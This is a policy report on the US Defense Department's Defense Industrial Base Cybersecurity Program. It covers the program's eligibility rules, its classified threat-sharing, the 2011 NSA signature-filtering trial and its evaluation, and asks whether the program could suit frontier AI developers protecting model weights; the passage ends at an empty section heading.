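# The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program as a Model for Sharing Classified Threat Information with AI Developers

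## What the program is and the terms needed to follow it

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program (DIB CS Program) is a voluntary arrangement between the US Department of Defense and the companies that work for it. The "defense industrial base" is all the firms that research, design, build and maintain military equipment and its parts. The department gives member companies information about the hackers who target them, some of it classified, and the companies tell the department what they see on their own networks. Membership is free, and either side can end it at any time. The program had about 1,300 member companies in May 2026 (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*). Its terms are in 32 CFR Part 236, a federal regulation last amended in 2024 (eCFR, 2015, *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity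 (CS) Activities*).

Foreign intelligence services might want to copy the work of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as well as that of arms makers. A frontier developer's main product is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Whether the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, which was designed for defense contractors, would also suit these companies depends largely on the difference between joining the program and receiving its classified information. A contractor can now join without a security clearance but still needs one to receive the classified information.

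### Why the department set it up

A company that builds fighter jets does its secret work on isolated systems, but it also keeps a great deal of technical material on office networks connected to the internet. Foreign hackers targeted those networks in the 2000s. In an August 2011 speech, William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the department had lost terabytes of data from contractors' corporate networks over the previous decade (Miles, *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*). Some of the data was mundane, such as specifications for small parts of tanks and submarines, but Lynn said a great deal of it concerned sensitive systems, including aircraft avionics, surveillance technology and satellite communications.

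Dollar estimates are less certain. In *Defense Dept., Industry Join to Protect Data*, Nakashima (2009) reported losses of at least $100 billion over two years, reflecting both the cost of producing the data and its value to an adversary, but attributed the figure only to "some estimates".

The department worried about unclassified files because they can become sensitive when combined. A thousand harmless documents about one aircraft, for example, can add up to a description of it. Carey (2007), in *Editor's Note*, recorded an October 2007 speech in which John Grimes, then the department's Chief Information Officer, said that once someone had taken the information out and aggregated it, it became "highly classified, highly sensitive".

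The government knew a good deal about the thieves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tracked some of them, as did military units that defend the department's networks. Publishing that knowledge would have ruined its value, because an attacker who learns that the United States has identified his server abandons it and may work out how it was found. The companies had the traces left by the break-ins, but they had their own reasons not to disclose them. Nextgov's *Defense contractors receive classified information on hacker threats* (2009) lists fear of bad press and of losing future business. Some executives also feared that hackers would try harder if they learned that the military was helping to guard a company's networks.

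### Classified information, clearances and covered defense information

Classified information is information that an authorized official has marked Confidential, Secret, or Top Secret because its disclosure could harm national security. Disclosure could cause damage at the Confidential level, serious damage at the Secret level, and "exceptionally grave" damage at the Top Secret level. Agencies further restrict access to some intelligence according to the source or method that produced it, and a report on foreign hackers can easily carry such restrictions from the start.

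Two kinds of clearance govern who may see classified information. A personnel clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may have access up to a stated level, though the person must also need the specific item for work. A facility clearance is the equivalent finding about a company as an organization, rather than about a building, and does not by itself let the company keep secret documents on its premises. The eCFR text lists approved safeguarding for Secret material as a separate condition for receiving classified threat information electronically.

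The term "cleared defense contractor" usually means a company that has a facility clearance and classified contracts with the Defense Department. The regulation's definition is a little wider and also includes companies that hold a clearance in order to bid.

Covered defense information is unclassified, but law or government policy restricts who may have it. It is mostly technical information with a military or space use that the department supplied to the contractor, or that the contractor produced or held in doing the work. Engineering drawings and source code can both qualify. The program exists to protect this information, which sits on unclassified systems. Companies therefore receive classified information to help them defend networks that are not allowed to hold classified information.

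### How an indicator reaches a firewall

An indicator is a technical trace of an attack that a defender can search for or block, such as an internet address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A signature is a pattern that a defender loads into a filter to recognize known malicious code or traffic. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Pentagon makes cyber intelligence sharing program* describes network providers scanning email entering contractors' networks against code signatures from the Pentagon.

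Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service has rented a server at the IP address 203.0.113.7 and plans to use it to steal files from a company that makes aircraft parts.

1. An NSA analyst writes this up. The address is only a number, but the report also reveals how the agency came by it, so the analyst marks the report Top Secret.
2. The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, which runs the program, wants to warn contractors. It needs the consent of the agency that owns the source. This is the slow step.
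3. If NSA lets the bare address go, without its history, the center sends it to every member as unclassified information. A technician adds it to the firewall's block list, and from then on the firewall drops any connection to that server.
4. If NSA agrees only to a Secret version, the warning can go to the Secret-level side of DIBNet, the program's web portal, which has a separate unclassified side. Members without clearances never see it. Members with clearances can read it, but their firewall belongs to an unclassified network, and typing a Secret address into it would put classified information where the rules forbid it.
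5. If NSA refuses altogether, no company hears anything.

Nakashima found in 2009 that reports based on classified data took an average of three weeks to compile, partly because the sources had to confirm that release would not endanger an investigation. "Clearly this needs to be a lot quicker," a Boeing vice president told her. The figure is old, and it describes the fuller reports, which covered who was behind an attack and what methods they used. Alerts that only flagged a suspicious address went out quickly, as did warnings that began with a company. Nakashima watched an analyst email 28 contractors at 2:42 p.m. about malicious code that one firm had reported that morning.

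The department addressed the problem by splitting the information into two parts. According to a Department of Defense fact sheet from May 2012, members receive unclassified indicators together with "related, classified contextual information", and can decide whether to load the indicators into their own filters. Under this design, a company without clearances gets the indicators to block but not the context that explains them. How much it loses depends on how often the agencies release indicators without that context, for which the fact sheet gives no figure. The split does not help in the fourth case above, where the indicator itself stays secret. The department's 2011 trial addressed that case by giving classified signatures to contractors or their internet providers for use in filtering.

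### Who does what

Several agencies are involved in the program. The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War, and its staff use the two names interchangeably. For example, both "DoD" and "DoW" appear in Kalka's 2026 slides, *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*.

The department's **Chief Information Officer** is responsible for the policy. The officer's office issued the current rule, and its program management office is the overall point of contact.

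The **Cyber Crime Center (DC3)** is an organization under the Air Force with a digital forensics laboratory and a training academy. It supports criminal and counterintelligence investigations as well as network defense. Within it, the DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE) runs the program from day to day. In a 2026 press release, DC3 described itself as administering the program, while a DC3 spokesperson told Host that the Chief Information Officer oversees it and DCISE handles enrollment and operations. These accounts are compatible because the Chief Information Officer sets the policy and DCISE, as part of DC3, deals with the companies.

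DCISE combines company reports with government reporting, open-source research and data from the security services it offers members. It shares the results mainly by encrypted email. Kalka, who directs DCISE, says the sharing is anonymous unless a company waives anonymity, which partly addresses companies' old fear of embarrassment. DCISE also receives the incident reports that defense contractors must file within 72 hours when an intrusion affects covered defense information. Their contracts require these reports whether or not they are members.

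**The National Security Agency (NSA)** supplies part of the intelligence. Robert Lentz, the official who oversaw the early program, told Nextgov that the sources included NSA's Threat Operations Center and the military task force that then guarded the department's networks. NSA also administers the accounts through which companies hold government encryption equipment and keys. A company needs one of these accounts before it can receive classified threat information electronically.

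**The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency** processes and issues facility clearances and monitors whether companies still qualify for them (Department of Defense, 2024). DCISE can admit a company to the program but cannot grant it a clearance, so a company that wants the classified feed must get one through this agency, which does not run the program.

The Department of Homeland Security joined the 2011 trial and became the government's contact for the internet providers in the service that followed.

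### From sixteen companies to an open program

In 2006 Lockheed Martin told government investigators about a suspicious intrusion into an unclassified network that handled data on the F-35 fighter. Air Force officials worried that other systems were vulnerable and widened the inquiry to the F-22, although Nakashima's sources said nobody had found evidence of stolen F-22 data. In early 2007 the Air Force formed a partnership with about a dozen companies that worked on the two jets, and the larger program grew from it.

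The Pentagon then called in the chief executives of the biggest contractors and told them, in a classified session, how badly hackers had penetrated their networks. Accounts of the date conflict. Nextgov puts the meeting in mid-2008 and says officials gave the executives temporary clearances for it. Nakashima dates a briefing to August 2007, and Grimes said that October that 20 chief executives had met about three months earlier. Carey published Grimes's remarks in December 2007, so the first such briefing must have taken place by then, and Nextgov either misdated it or described a second one. A temporary clearance of this kind lets an executive hear a briefing but does not give the company's technicians a steady supply of classified warnings.

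By the spring of 2009, the department was briefing members every two weeks on network weaknesses and particular threats, with an unclassified report for technicians and a classified one for context. It expected members to report intrusions within 72 hours, but reporting varied in practice. Lockheed's agreement allowed it to send samples of breach data to DC3, but the firm preferred to investigate its own intrusions. Northrop Grumman generally reported breaches to whichever military branch owned the contract. The contractors could also share information without the government, though the Pentagon could add intelligence that no company could collect for itself. According to NDISAC, an information-sharing body for the defense industry, the contractors created their own group in 2007 and chartered it in 2008.

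The Defense Department set up its task force on contractors' networks in early September 2007, according to a department spokesman cited in *DoD security outreach program will expand this year* (Goldman, 2009). DC3's chronology dates the start of DCISE's work to February 1, 2008. Nextgov reports that the legal terms took a year to settle after the September launch, so the sharing probably began before they were final. Sixteen companies took part in 2008, according to both a DC3 press release and MeriTalk's *DC3 Shows How Agencies Can Build Trust, Share Information*. By spring 2009, reports put the number at 28 or 30. The trial with classified signatures followed in 2011, with about 20 companies. The pilot program was capped at 36 companies, and Federal News Network's *DoD ready to meet pent up demand for cyber threat sharing program* reported that more than 250 others had asked to join by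 the time the cap was lifted. The department lifted it in May 2012, when a federal rule made the program permanent and opened it to cleared defense contractors that could safeguard classified information. An October 2015 rule dropped the safeguarding condition for membership. The latest rule, in force since April 11, 2024, admits any defense contractor that owns or operates an unclassified system with covered defense information on it, which the department estimates to be about 80,000 companies. Under this rule, only the classified feed requires a facility clearance.

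## The rules on eligibility, agreements and access to classified information

In 2012, a company had to be able to store Secret documents to join the DIB CS Program, even if it wanted only a list of hostile internet addresses. Since then, the Defense Department has dropped most of its conditions for joining, a few at a time, and applied them only to companies that want the classified feed.

| Condition | May 2012 | October 2015, as amended in 2016 | Since April 11, 2024 |
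|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | To join | To join | Only for the classified feed |
| Approved storage for Secret material | To join | Only for the classified feed | Only for the classified feed |
| Communications-security account (for government encryption equipment and keys) | To join | Only for the classified feed | Only for the classified feed |
| Access to the department's secure voice and data systems | To join | Only for the classified feed | Only for the classified feed |
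| Digital identity certificate | To join | To join | Not needed |
| Unclassified system with covered defense information on it | To join | Not listed | To join |
| Signed Framework Agreement | To join | To join | To join |

The October 2015 text required an active facility clearance without specifying a level. A year later, the Department of Defense (2016) added that the clearance had to be at least Secret. Users also needed a digital certificate, which cost about $175, to prove their identity online. The department dropped this requirement for both voluntary and mandatory reporting in 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DoD expands contractor cybersecurity information sharing program* (2024).

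Now that a clearance is no longer required, eligibility depends mainly on the condition about covered defense information. A company qualifies because its defense work has put such information on its network, regardless of how attractive a target it is to foreign intelligence services. Model weights that an AI developer trains for its own business would not count, so a developer without a suitable defense agreement could not join.

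### Why the department changed the conditions

The Department of Defense (2012) justified the first rule by citing an "imminent threat" to national security and the fact that companies could not receive its warnings until the rule was in force. It did not separately explain why members needed a clearance. The closest it came to a reason was its concern that an attacker already inside a member's network might read the warnings, making them useless to every other member. This concern justifies handling the warnings carefully, but it is a weak argument for requiring a clearance, because a facility clearance does not show that a company's office network is free of intruders.

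Twelve respondents sent fifty comments on the 2012 rule, and four of the comments questioned the program's eligibility and scope. In its 2013 final rule, the Department of Defense quoted the complaint that the program was "under inclusive or overly restrictive" because it required companies to have both a clearance and a communications-security account.

Congress prompted the next revision by requiring defense contractors to report cyber incidents quickly, a duty the Department of Defense had to write into its regulation. In an October 2015 notice, the department also widened the program, reasoning that broader participation would give members more insight into the attackers. One commenter urged it not to admit new types of company until it had dealt with operational, privacy and security concerns. The department replied in 2016 that any further expansion would go through public rulemaking.

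The March 2024 notice behind the current eCFR text gives fuller reasons for widening eligibility. The share of applications from ineligible contractors had risen from 10% in 2016 to 45% in 2022. Industry associations, universities and companies had told the department to look beyond cleared firms. Smaller contractors have less to spend on security, so attackers may use them as a way in. The department also wanted the program to match its reporting rules more closely, since many companies had to report break-ins to DC3 but could not join the program through which DC3 sent out warnings.

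One commenter on that rule asked the department to attach an "impact statement" to information for uncleared firms, explaining why the information mattered. The department cited its existing guides for classifying and marking documents but did not promise to add such statements. Another commenter asked whether a company's access would depend on its cybersecurity certification or assessment score. The department answered that those scores were controlled information that the program did not have. A badly defended member can therefore receive the same unclassified warnings as a well-defended one, and the risk that worried the department in 2012 has presumably grown with the membership.

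### Joining, step by step

1. The company applies through DIBNet. The department estimates that the form takes 20 minutes.
2. The department verifies that the company is a defense contractor with covered defense information on an unclassified system.
3. Only then does the department show the company the Framework Agreement, the standard contract between the government and each member. A commenter asked for a public copy, so that firms could check the terms before applying, and the department pointed to its fact sheets instead. In 2012 it expected the Chief Information Officers of the two sides, or people of similar rank, to sign.
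4. The company names its contact persons and gives their citizenship, plus their clearance details if it wants classified information. The government checks these before anyone may act for the company. The rule used to suggest three to ten contacts, but the department deleted the numbers in 2024 because large firms may want more and small firms fewer.
5. The contacts start using the unclassified side of DIBNet. They can download threat reports as documents or data files, or connect their own software to the portal. The department invites new members to an orientation session and all members to quarterly meetings.

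Many small companies hire an outside firm to run their security. A program member that does this must name the firm to the government and sign an amendment to the Framework Agreement. The government decides whether the firm is eligible and can protect the information, and the firm then signs a binding agreement with the member. The firm does not need to have covered defense information of its own.

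The 2012 rule also required each company to review whether its practices were legal before it shared anything. The current rule no longer requires this review, although companies must still obey the laws on intercepting and disclosing communications.

### Receiving the classified information

To receive classified threat information electronically, a member must be a cleared defense contractor and, under section 236.7 of the eCFR text, have a facility clearance at Secret or above, a communications-security account, approved storage, and access to the secure voice and data systems.

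In 2016 the Department of Defense put the cost of setting up electronic receipt at about $4,500. Every member already had a clearance then, so the figure presumably excludes the cost of getting one.

The clearance is also the hardest condition for a company to meet on its own initiative. According to the 2024 notice, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency may clear companies whose government work involves accessing or creating classified information. The notice does not list interest in receiving threat reports as a ground for clearance. A company with only unclassified contracts would probably have to win classified work first, or at least bid for it.

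Consider a company of 40 people that machines rotor brackets for a military helicopter. It keeps the drawings, which the department has marked for restricted distribution, on an ordinary office server, and it has no clearance. Its customer is a large contractor that meets all four conditions. If both join, they can receive the following:

| | Parts maker | Large contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified indicators and threat reports | Yes | Yes |
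| Malware analysis and advice on repairing damage | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanges with DC3's analysts, and unclassified meetings | Yes | Yes |
| Secret-level side of DIBNet | No | Yes |
| Classified context for the unclassified indicators | No | Yes |

A cleared company without approved storage has the same electronic access as the parts maker in the table. Section 236.7 sets no conditions for in-person classified briefings.

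Suppose DC3 sends the large contractor an unclassified warning about hackers who are after rotor drawings. The contractor may not forward it to the parts maker unless the regulation allows it or the government gives written permission. This rule covers any government information a member shares outside its own company, even with someone who has a clearance. Without such an exception, the parts maker has to get the warning from DC3 as a member, and it could not join before April 2024. The department hinted at this problem when it listed "a vulnerable DoD supply chain" among its reasons for the change.

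### What each side may do with the other's information

The regulation limits how members may use the information they receive, which it calls "government furnished information", and the limits apply to unclassified warnings too. Under section 236.5, a member may use it only on systems in the United States that hold covered defense information or that support military transport and logistics the government has designated as critical. Read literally, the rule bars a member from loading an indicator into the firewall of a separate network that carries only commercial work. An AI developer's training cluster could easily fall outside the permitted systems, and the developer would then need written permission to protect its most valuable asset with the program's indicators.

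Within a member company, only US citizens who need the information may see it. The government can make exceptions for a foreign employee or an overseas system if the company shows it has suitable protections. Members must be able to encrypt the information when they share it internally. They may not sell it, license it or build it into their products, though a member that sells security services can seek approval to act as another member's provider.

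Information from companies is subject to different rules. DC3 shares its anonymized products with members, department staff and other federal agencies. The regulation defines company-identifying information broadly, including details that identify a company only in combination, such as a program description and a facility's location. This matters for specialized suppliers, because mentioning a bracket that only one firm makes would identify that firm.

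Anonymity protects a company from its competitors more than from the government. Section 236.4 lets the Department of Defense release identifying and proprietary details to law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators, to organizations that the incident may affect or that can help with it, and for national security purposes. The department must try to include only what the recipient needs. Support contractors can also see the material, but they must sign non-disclosure terms, and a company can sue them if they misuse its data. In 2016 the department refused a commenter's request to limit all use of the information to cybersecurity, because the underlying laws authorize other uses.

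The mandatory incident report has the weakest protection. The department treats it as information created for the department, and may release it for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal restrictions. A narrower list of permitted releases applies to a company's other data, such as a copy of a hacked server's disk, unless that data includes the department's own information.

The public can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2012 and 2015, the government promised to protect sensitive company information by asserting the exemptions that applied. In the current regulation, it promises only to notify the company of a request. When a commenter asked in 2024 whether rights and responsibilities had changed, the department answered that they had not. It may well continue to assert the exemptions, but a company can no longer cite the regulation's promise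 that it will.

The government agrees to share information "to the greatest extent possible", but it sets no minimum number of reports or deadline for sending them, and it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Members act on what they receive at their own risk and expense, so the parts maker bears the loss if it blocks an address that turns out to belong to a customer. Membership brings no government endorsement or advantage in bidding for contracts.

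A company that leaves the program must still keep what it learned confidential, and the government can order it to return or destroy the material. The same applies if the company stops being a defense contractor or its clearance falls below Secret. The clearance provision dates from 2012, when every member had a clearance, and it fits awkwardly now that the program admits companies without one.

### The 72-hour reporting clause

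In procurement contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Defense Department's supplement to the federal contracting rules, requires contractors to report break-ins within 72 hours. Section 236.4 sets the same reporting requirements for every kind of agreement that involves covered defense information, including grants.

If the parts maker discovers on Monday morning that someone has broken into the server with its drawings, it has until Thursday morning to report through DIBNet. It must look for evidence of which computers, accounts and files the intruder reached. It must send DC3 any malicious software it isolates, and keep copies of the affected systems and the relevant network traffic for at least 90 days in case the department wants them. If the department asks for access to more information or equipment for a forensic analysis, the company must provide it. As a subcontractor, it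 reports directly to the department, and also notifies its customer and provides the report number.

A commenter doubted that companies could meet the 72-hour reporting deadline. The Department of Defense replied that the program had used this deadline since its pilot in 2008 and that it had proved "an effective balance". A company should report what it knows by then and add the rest later. If it thinks some detail is too sensitive to hand over, it can raise this with the official in charge of its contract and, if that doesn't resolve it, use the contract's dispute procedure.

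Companies can also voluntarily report incidents that the mandatory rules don't cover, such as a suspicious email that nobody opened or an attack on a system with no defense information. Voluntary reports have no deadline. The department estimated in 2015 that a mandatory report would take seven hours of work, and in 2024 that a voluntary one would take two.

Under the 2012 rule, companies took on the duty to report break-ins within 72 hours by joining the voluntary program. The 2015 rule extended that duty to contractors generally, so the department is now legally entitled to reports of the most serious break-ins whether or not the victims are members. A similar program for another industry would have to rely on goodwill for those reports unless it also copied the contract clause that imposes the duty.

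### Legal protection and the 2015 act

A company that reports a break-in to the government may worry that customers or shareholders will use the report in a lawsuit. Two federal statutes on contractors' incident reports, 10 U.S.C. 391 and 393, contain liability protections. The protections took effect after the Department of Defense had published its October 2015 rule, and in 2016 the department said it would implement them in a later rulemaking. The text of Part 236 in force in June 2026 still had no liability provision, so a company would have to rely on the statutes themselves.

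The broader protection is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called "CISA 2015" to distinguish it from the federal agency with the same initials. The act gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities with the government or each other, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The act covers voluntary sharing, and Part 236 does not mention it, so the act's own terms determine whether a particular report to DC3 qualifies for its liability protection.

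Congress wrote the act to expire on September 30, 2025, and has since extended it for short periods. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again in early 2026, after which Congress extended it to September 30, 2026. The latest extension, in a stopgap funding bill, runs to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

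A longer renewal has wide support but faces obstacles in the Senate. Section 1706 of the House's annual defense policy bill would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress on November 1 to keep that section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed in July over military action against Iran and the bill's cost. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, separately insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

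The act was therefore in force in early December 2026, with about a week left to run. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step toward a bill combining government funding and possibly the defense policy bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that negotiations were continuing and that the text might appear that weekend. Negotiators were also discussing stopgap funding into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Neither report mentions the 2015 act, which a funding extension would renew only if Congress included it by name.

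If the 2015 act lapsed, the DIB CS Program and the 72-hour reporting duty would continue, because the department bases Part 236 on other laws. But new voluntary sharing would lose the act's protection, and a company's lawyers might then advise it to send the government only what its contracts require.

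## The 2011 trial of National Security Agency signatures

In 2011 the Defense Department tried a way around the rule against putting Secret indicators in a contractor's unclassified firewall. It gave classified NSA signatures to contractors' internet providers, which used them to filter the contractors' traffic. The trial is the only known field test of whether classified data protects defense contractors. Officials praised it while it was running, but Carnegie Mellon University evaluated it for the department and found that NSA had supplied few signatures the companies did not already know.

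### How the filtering worked

AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink did the filtering, according to Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011). A contractor could also receive the signatures directly. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, described both routes in its *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012). Public accounts cover the internet providers in much more detail, and none gives the number of contractors that used each route.

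The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National Cyber Security Division* (2012), which covers both the trial and its successor, describes two ways the providers could stop an attack. They could quarantine infected email before it reached the contractor, or they could use "DNS sinkholing", which relies on the internet's domain name system. To reach a site by name, a computer first requests the site's numerical address from a server. If the name is on the provider's list of hostile sites, the provider blocks the request or sends the computer somewhere harmless.

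Suppose NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service will email an infected invoice to a helicopter maker, and that the malware inside will receive commands from update-check.example.

1. NSA classifies the domain name and the file's fingerprint as Secret.
2. The Defense Department sends both to the helicopter maker's internet provider over a secure channel. Provider employees with clearances load them into the filters as signatures.
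3. The email reaches the provider on its way to the helicopter maker. The filter recognizes the file and holds the message, so no engineer ever sees it.
4. The hackers send a second email with a slightly altered file, which no longer matches the fingerprint. An engineer opens it, and the malware asks for the address of update-check.example. The provider diverts the request, and the malware never gets its orders.

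The helicopter maker benefits from Secret information that it never holds. The contractors in the trial presumably all had clearances, but the method does not require them, because the provider handles the information. A company without a clearance could therefore benefit from classified information this way, which it cannot do through the classified side of DIBNet.

A sinkhole does not stop malware that contacts a numerical address directly, because that malware never looks up a domain name. Hackers can also register a new domain cheaply, and they may notice that their malware has stopped contacting them and guess why.

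Under this arrangement the government did not have to watch the contractors' networks. In his August 2011 speech, Lynn said that the government was "not monitoring, intercepting, or storing any private sector communications", according to DoDBuzz's *DoD: 'Terabytes' of data lost to cyber snooping* (2011). But the internet providers were scanning the traffic, and federal wiretap law forbids intercepting electronic communications without a court order or the consent of one of the parties. Some Justice Department officials worried that the trial would break privacy law.

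The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked how a provider could detect and stop malicious code without capturing it. NSA said it would neither filter the traffic nor receive the captured code. EPIC sued the Department of Homeland Security for records in March 2012. A year later, it said the documents showed the Defense Department advising companies on how to circumvent the wiretap law, though this was its own interpretation as the plaintiff. The successor program relied on consent, and each participating company had to confirm for itself that its users had agreed to the monitoring.

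Under the trial's successor program, a provider needed a contractor's permission to tell the government that a signature had matched, and could then report little more than that the match had occurred. These limits helped protect privacy but probably made it harder for NSA to learn which of its signatures were useful.

### When it ran and who took part

Sources differ slightly on when the trial began. The Washington Post put the start in May 2011, which fits the account of Lynn's announcement in the U.S. Air Force's *Lynn outlines new cybersecurity effort*. Infosecurity Magazine's *DHS teams with DoD on cybersecurity project with industry* gives June. Miles said in mid-August that the 90-day trial was about half over, which implies a start around the beginning of July. Perhaps the department counted from the day the filters went live. The trial ran well past 90 days, because the department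 extended it in August and the Obama administration continued it in November for at least another 120 days.

Sources also disagree about the number of contractors. Reports in June 2011 gave 15, Lynn said "about 20" in August, and both Reuters and ExecutiveGov gave 17 in January 2012. None of them explains the differences. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the department expanded the trial beyond the first 20 companies in August, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 17 five months later.

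The best figure for the period around the evaluation is 17, because two outlets gave it in the month the findings became public. Lynn may have rounded up. Or he may have included the three internet providers, which would bring the total to 20. ExecutiveGov mixed the providers into its list of defense companies, but this explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, and no source confirms it.

In the trial, NSA offered its signatures to the contractors least likely to need them. The participants included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, CSC and SAIC, all very large contractors that could afford their own teams to track hackers. They had also been exchanging warnings with one another for several years.

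### Lynn's claims at the midpoint

In his August speech, Lynn called the signatures the government's "special sauce". According to Miles, he said the trial had "shown us hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. He added that the trial appeared to be cost-effective and that the department hoped to bring in more companies.

It is unclear whom Lynn meant by "us." If he meant the Defense Department, he was describing signatures that were new to the government but may already have been familiar to the contractors. If he meant the contractors, his claim conflicts with what Carnegie Mellon later found. He gave no breakdown that would show which he meant.

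The claim about intrusions has a different weakness, which is that it does not show how much the classified signatures added. An internet provider filters email before it reaches the contractor, so the provider's count of blocked messages includes any that the contractor's own defenses would have stopped. Lynn did not say how many of those there were. He was also promoting a program that he wanted to expand.

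### What Carnegie Mellon found

The Defense Department gave the Carnegie Mellon study to Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it. The public knows its contents secondhand, from the Washington Post's report that week and from people who discussed the study afterward. The Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* reproduces the opening of the Post's article, and ExecutiveGov summarized the article's figures.

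The researchers concluded that internet providers could be trusted with NSA's data and that the government could avoid monitoring private networks directly. They also thought the measures could particularly help companies with less mature defenses. ExecutiveGov misreported these findings, saying that government monitoring itself could help such companies, which is nearly the opposite of the Post's account.

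In the early stages of the trial, the signatures were "stale when deployed", and in many cases they stopped only intrusions that the companies could have blocked themselves. A signature goes stale when the hackers move to a new domain or alter their file, because the filter no longer matches what they use. The published accounts don't explain what caused the delay, but the successor program's procedures suggest one possible reason. Its analysts tested indicators before releasing them, to make sure that they would not block legitimate traffic. Such testing is sensible, but it gives the hackers more time to change their domains or files.

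Levin gave the best independent confirmation of the Post's story, though he gave no numbers. At the hearing in March 2012 he told senators that, according to the study, NSA had provided few signatures the companies did not already know. He also said, in a point missing from the press summaries, that in many cases the companies had detected advanced threats without signatures, using methods NSA probably did not know about. For example, a company might notice an engineer's computer sending large files abroad at three in the morning without having seen the malware responsible.

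### Two cases out of 52

The only published figure comes from the Post, as cited by ExecutiveGov. Two of the 52 detected cases of malicious activity were found because of NSA data that the companies did not already have.

Two out of 52 is 3.8%, but chance can strongly affect a sample this small. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 13%. If the true share were 13%, a sample of 52 would contain two or fewer such cases only about one time in 40. Even at the top of that range, the classified data would have made the difference in about one detected case in eight.

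The cases were probably not independent. Hackers often send the same file to several contractors in one campaign, and a single signature can then account for several cases. If both of NSA's cases came from one campaign, the agency had only one independent success, and the uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates.

It is also unclear what the evaluators counted as a case. Fifty-two cases among 17 contractors is about three each, which seems very low for some of the most heavily targeted companies in the country. A case was probably more than one blocked email, or else the evaluators examined only a short period or a selection of incidents. This may explain why Lynn spoke of hundreds of intrusions. If 3.8% of, say, 300 stopped intrusions had depended on NSA's data, that would be 11 or 12. The two counts may measure different things without contradicting each other, since Lynn counted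 everything the filters stopped and the evaluators asked how much of it was new.

There are several other reasons not to treat 3.8% as the value of classified threat data in general:

- **Undetected attacks.** The 52 cases are only the ones that somebody noticed. Suppose hackers also got into the contractors' networks 50 times without anyone noticing. NSA's signatures missed those attacks too, so its share of all attacks would fall to 2 in 102, or about 2%. But there would also be far more for better signatures to catch.
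- **Differences between companies.** A signature that Lockheed Martin already has may be new to a firm with 40 employees. The share would probably be higher among smaller contractors, though the trial does not seem to have included any.
- **Seriousness.** In a simple count, a clumsy phishing email weighs as much as an attempt to steal an aircraft's avionics designs. If either of NSA's two cases was of the second sort, the whole trial may have been worth the money.
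- **Later improvement.** Fresher signatures might have caught more. The evaluators studied the early part of the trial, and nobody has published a comparable figure for any later period.

The evidence still fairly strongly suggests that the signatures added little for the contractors that took part. The department had picked capable companies, given them signatures from its best intelligence agency, and found that they already knew nearly all of what it shared. The trial doesn't settle whether smaller companies would benefit. The researchers' view that less mature companies could benefit is plausible, but the public accounts contain no measurements to support it.

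### How officials replied

General Keith Alexander, who ran both NSA and US Cyber Command, the military command responsible for defending the department's networks, answered Levin at the same hearing. He did not dispute the findings and called the report important, but said that the assessment had come "early on" in the trial, which "does not mean that we cannot do better". He thought the government and industry each saw attacks that the other missed. The trial had got them talking, he said, and "we are getting better". Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD* reported more firmly that the department had learned lessons from the initial shortcomings and applied them. Alexander may well have been right about the improvement, but neither his testimony nor the article includes figures that would show it.

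His best argument was about speed. He told the senators that his people had once seen an adversary trying to take about three gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. They saw it from outside the United States and then had to find somebody at the company to warn, which he compared to mailing someone a letter to say they are under attack. A filter at the internet provider could act much faster if it already had the right signature.

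Senator Kay Hagan asked whether NSA's signatures could defend critical infrastructure against hostile states, or whether companies also had to fix their own weaknesses. Alexander said both were necessary. Earlier in the hearing, he had cited an estimate from a former head of NSA's defensive branch that basic network hygiene would stop 80% of attacks. The estimate is informal and second-hand, but if it is roughly right, a badly defended company would gain more from installing updates than from receiving secret signatures.

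Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, told Reuters in January 2012 that most partnerships between government and business added little to cybersecurity, but that the trial partnership had shown it could provide "some additional measure of protection". He called the program "one additional tool" and acknowledged legal, technical and policy problems.

The Department of Homeland Security took over dealings with the internet providers in January 2012 and ran a 180-day successor pilot. The government made the arrangement permanent in May 2012. The department later wrote that the pilot had met its goal of sharing threat information effectively with the providers. That goal concerned delivery, so the department could have met it even if the signatures were no more current than before.

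## What the program's own records show about membership and output

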